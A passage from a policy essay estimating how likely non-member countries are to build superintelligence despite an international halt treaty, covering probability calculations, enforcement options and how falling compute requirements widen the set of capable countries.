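A coalition that included both leaders and the chip-making states might leave each remaining outsider with only a slim chance of success. If that chance is 1 percent a year, the probability that one outsider succeeds within 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With five outsiders, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To keep that probability below 10 percent, the coalition would have to hold each outsider's yearly chance to about 0.1 percent.

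These figures assume that the outsiders' chances are independent of one another and never change. The table shows what happens if either assumption fails.

| Each outsider's yearly chance | One outsider, 20 years | Five outsiders, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent throughout | 18% | 63% |
| 1 percent, doubling every five years | 54% | 98% |
| 1 percent, halving every five years | 9% | 38% |
| 1 percent, but all five succeed or fail together | 18% | 18% |

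The chances would be correlated if they depended on something the outsiders had in common. Superintelligence might need an insight that nobody will have for 50 years, in which case all five fail, or somebody might publish that insight next year and all five could use it. Correlation makes the total risk smaller than 63 percent, but it also makes recruitment less useful. If the five succeed or fail together, persuading four of them to join still leaves an 18 percent risk. The coalition would do better to target whatever the five share, such as a common source of smuggled chips or a flow of published research.

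A change in the yearly chance matters more. Better methods would raise it, so an outsider that is harmless in the first five years could be the most dangerous one in the last five. Wear on old chips and better intelligence gathering would lower it. MIRI's draft provides for some of this. Its Technical Body can change the compute limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council objects. But lower limits bind only members, so the coalition would have to tighten its embargo on outsiders or sabotage more of their projects as the years passed.

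The 1 percent figure is invented, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. It is practically zero for a government that has no chips and no interest in getting any, so adding a hundred such governments to the calculation changes almost nothing.

### Whether everyone has to join

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective. They also believe that a coalition led by the United States and China would be sufficient if it were worried enough about superintelligence. Both can be true because a halt can extend to countries that have not agreed to it. If France refused to sign, for example, it still would not build superintelligence if it could not get chips and feared sanctions. The estimate of a couple of years is for the same two-country agreement without such enforcement.

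The two claims are therefore consistent, but only if enforcement works nearly everywhere. Scher and colleagues say the coalition could bring in other developers or "sufficiently suppress" their work, but they don't say how much suppression is sufficient. By the calculation above, with five determined outsiders and a 20-year ban, the coalition would have to keep each one's chance of success to about one in a thousand per year. MIRI is less worried about non-members and concludes that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker". That is reasonable if the countries that stay out have few chips, but much less so if they include France and India.

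Some critics think no treaty could stop outsiders from building superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would kill everyone, a diplomatic agreement is absurdly weak, and only a world government could enforce a ban. That government would have to isolate everyone who knows how to build advanced AI, hunt down those who refused, and accept a nuclear war with China if China resisted. The critics don't recommend this and doubt it would succeed. They want to show that treaty supporters haven't faced what follows from their own premises.

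Defenders usually reply that a few great powers could agree to destroy any large data centre they can't monitor, which would be hard to arrange but far easier than a world government. They disagree about which powers are needed. Some include Russia, while others think export controls could constrain Russia well enough and that India matters more. If Russia and India worked together outside the coalition, they would still have to get most of their chips from American or Chinese suppliers.

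A world government would also leave part of the problem unsolved. A secret project can exist inside a state that has signed the relevant treaties, as Iraq's nuclear programme did, and a world government would need the same satellites, informants and inspectors to find it. It would have the right to enter every building, a real advantage over a coalition that has to ask. But the critics are right that a treaty relies on governments continuing to enforce it for decades at considerable risk to themselves, and that the less hardware a project needs, the more enforcement would have to resemble a world government's.

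Others think the problem is exaggerated because hardly any country could build superintelligence. There is good evidence for this today. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* projects that the United States will have 73 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2030, and that the ten largest national markets will have 93 percent. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that the United States and China also have far more top AI researchers than other countries. Forethought advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI themselves because catching up would be so hard.

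If this is right, a coalition of perhaps ten countries would leave out only 7 percent of capacity in 2030, but that is about 3.4 gigawatts, enough to run 2.6 million H100s. No single country would have all of it, and most of the owners would have no intention of building superintelligence. Still, a country with a negligible share of the world's chips could have enough for a very large training run.

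The number of capable countries also depends on the date. Suppose a dangerous project needs 3 million H100s today, which only the United States could comfortably supply. If better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, it falls to 240,000 after 2.3 years, about what India has now. After four years it is 37,000, and Japan's planned cluster would be more than large enough. By then, a coalition that needed only two members at the start would need a dozen countries to agree, or at least comply.
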